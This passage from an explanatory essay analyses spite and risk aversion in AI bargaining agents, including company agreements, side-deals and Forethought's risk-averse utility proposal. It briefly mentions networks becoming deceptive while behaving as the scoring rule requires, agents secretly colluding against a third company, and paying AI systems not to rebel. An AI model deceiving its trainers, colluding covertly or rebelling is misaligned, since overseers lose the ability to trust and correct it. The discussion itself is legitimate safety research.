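- If rough motives form early in training and later harden into goals, keeping spite out of the early motives could help. Developers would have to predict which motives a training method produces and what those motives turn into.
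- If the outcome depends only on the scoring rule and on what neural networks learn most easily, a scoring rule that rewards less spite could help. It would fail if networks tended to become deceptive, pursuing other goals while behaving as the rule required.

### Would a kinder agent get worse deals?

A company might refuse all of these measures for fear that rivals will exploit an agent with no spite. The earlier examples support this worry. In the ultimatum game, a visibly spiteful responder got 25 units out of 100, while a selfish one got 1. In the cluster example, a company lost money by switching to a selfish agent while its rival kept a spiteful one.

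Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system that shares human values could get worse offers if others thought it less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small because other agents will underreact. Those agents may not know what shaped the system's preferences, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy before anyone reduced its spite. Macé and colleagues add that if reducing spite matters mainly when alignment has failed, the system getting the worse offers will probably be one whose goals people don't share. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

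The first part of this reply is convincing for spite that came from relative scoring, human examples or faulty generalization. Rivals may never have noticed such spite, in which case a company loses no bargaining power by removing it. The reply is much weaker for spite that spread because rivals could see it and gave way. If rivals underreact, such spite gains a company nothing and there is little pressure to adopt it, but if they react as the models assume, a company that removes it loses bargaining power. The second part concerns catastrophic failures of alignment, so it does not help a drug company whose agent is doing roughly what the company wants.

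Such a company can often protect itself by restricting a selfish agent instead. In the ultimatum game, a selfish agent inside a program that blocks any share below half would get 50, twice what the spiteful agent gets, provided the proposer could verify the program. The company would lose flexibility, as described earlier, but its agent wouldn't want anyone to lose. In joint work like the combined treatment, the company has no advantage from spite to protect, because visible spite already lowers its earnings.

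### Agreeing to limit changes

Companies that all lose from harsh agents could agree not to build them. Suppose the two companies in the cluster promise to keep their agents selfish, and each will permanently switch its agent to a spite weight of −1/3 if it sees the other cheat. A company that cheats by visibly changing its agent's weight to −1 earns 18 instead of 16 in the first month. After that, both agents have a weight of −1/3, and the company earns 13.5 a month. Cheating pays only if the company values a dollar next month at less than about 44 cents today.

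Secretly breaking an agreement not to make agents more spiteful brings no advantage, because a rival that can't see the spite doesn't back down. Miller and colleagues likewise think that observability makes agreements among AGIs to limit such changes more stable. Secret cheating does bring an advantage if developers select agents by their margin over rivals, because hidden spite then raises an agent's score.

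Private side-deals are harder to prevent. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maximizer has promised never to put less than half of its weight on paperclips, but it breaks that promise to win over a single neighbour, and only that neighbour can see the breach.

The danger of such side-deals depends on whether the neighbour welcomes what the agent shows it in private. The victim of a vengeful agent has good reason to report it, though it may struggle to prove what it was shown. A neighbour that gains an ally will keep quiet. For example, two companies could secretly make their agents loyal to each other and hostile to a third, which would see only that it kept getting bad deals. Agreements will therefore probably work better against general spite than against favouritism.

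Because a language model's values are hard to verify, companies could more easily agree on things an inspector can check, such as minimum shares written into the programs around their agents, or how developers score agents in training. They would also have to satisfy competition authorities. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners made their managers aggressive about output, and customers got more goods at lower prices. An agreement to make the managers gentler would have reversed that.

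### Making conflict unattractive

Developers could also give agents a value that works against conflict, such as an aversion to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to treat each additional dollar as worth less than the last. Its example is a utility function over wealth w, in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

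An agent with this function prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize, so it has little interest in small chances of enormous wealth. It would even choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources. Forethought wants such systems because developers could then pay them modest sums not to rebel. The paper is about AI systems and their developers, not agents that bargain with each other.

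The same function would still change how an agent bargains. In the earlier fight, now over $100, each side had an even chance of getting $80 or nothing. A selfish agent indifferent to risk would settle for anything above $40, and the risk-averse agent for about $32. Two risk-averse agents could therefore agree on any split between 32–68 and 68–32, a wider range than the 40–60 to 60–40 available to two agents indifferent to risk. This leaves more room for agents that misjudge each other to reach a deal.

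Risk aversion also makes an agent easier to exploit than removing spite does. A rival that knew about the risk aversion could offer $33 and keep $67. If companies chose agents by what they earned, they would soon replace this one with a bolder agent. Risk aversion could therefore be one of the first values that competition eliminates, unless both sides adopted it or a program guaranteed the agent a fair minimum. It also wouldn't remove an agent's existing desire to see a rival lose.

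Forethought gives some reasons to think developers could instil risk aversion. Developers can calculate exactly which of two gambles is the right choice, so they can reward it accurately, which is hard to do for a goal like following instructions. Forethought reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But an agent that is too risk-averse might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain payment of $394.

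Companies may not want cautious negotiators. Forethought notes that hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money take more risks with the fund's, and suggests that developers could pay AI systems in a similar way. An agent paid this way might never risk rebelling, but it would be as willing as before to risk deadlock in negotiations over its company's patent.
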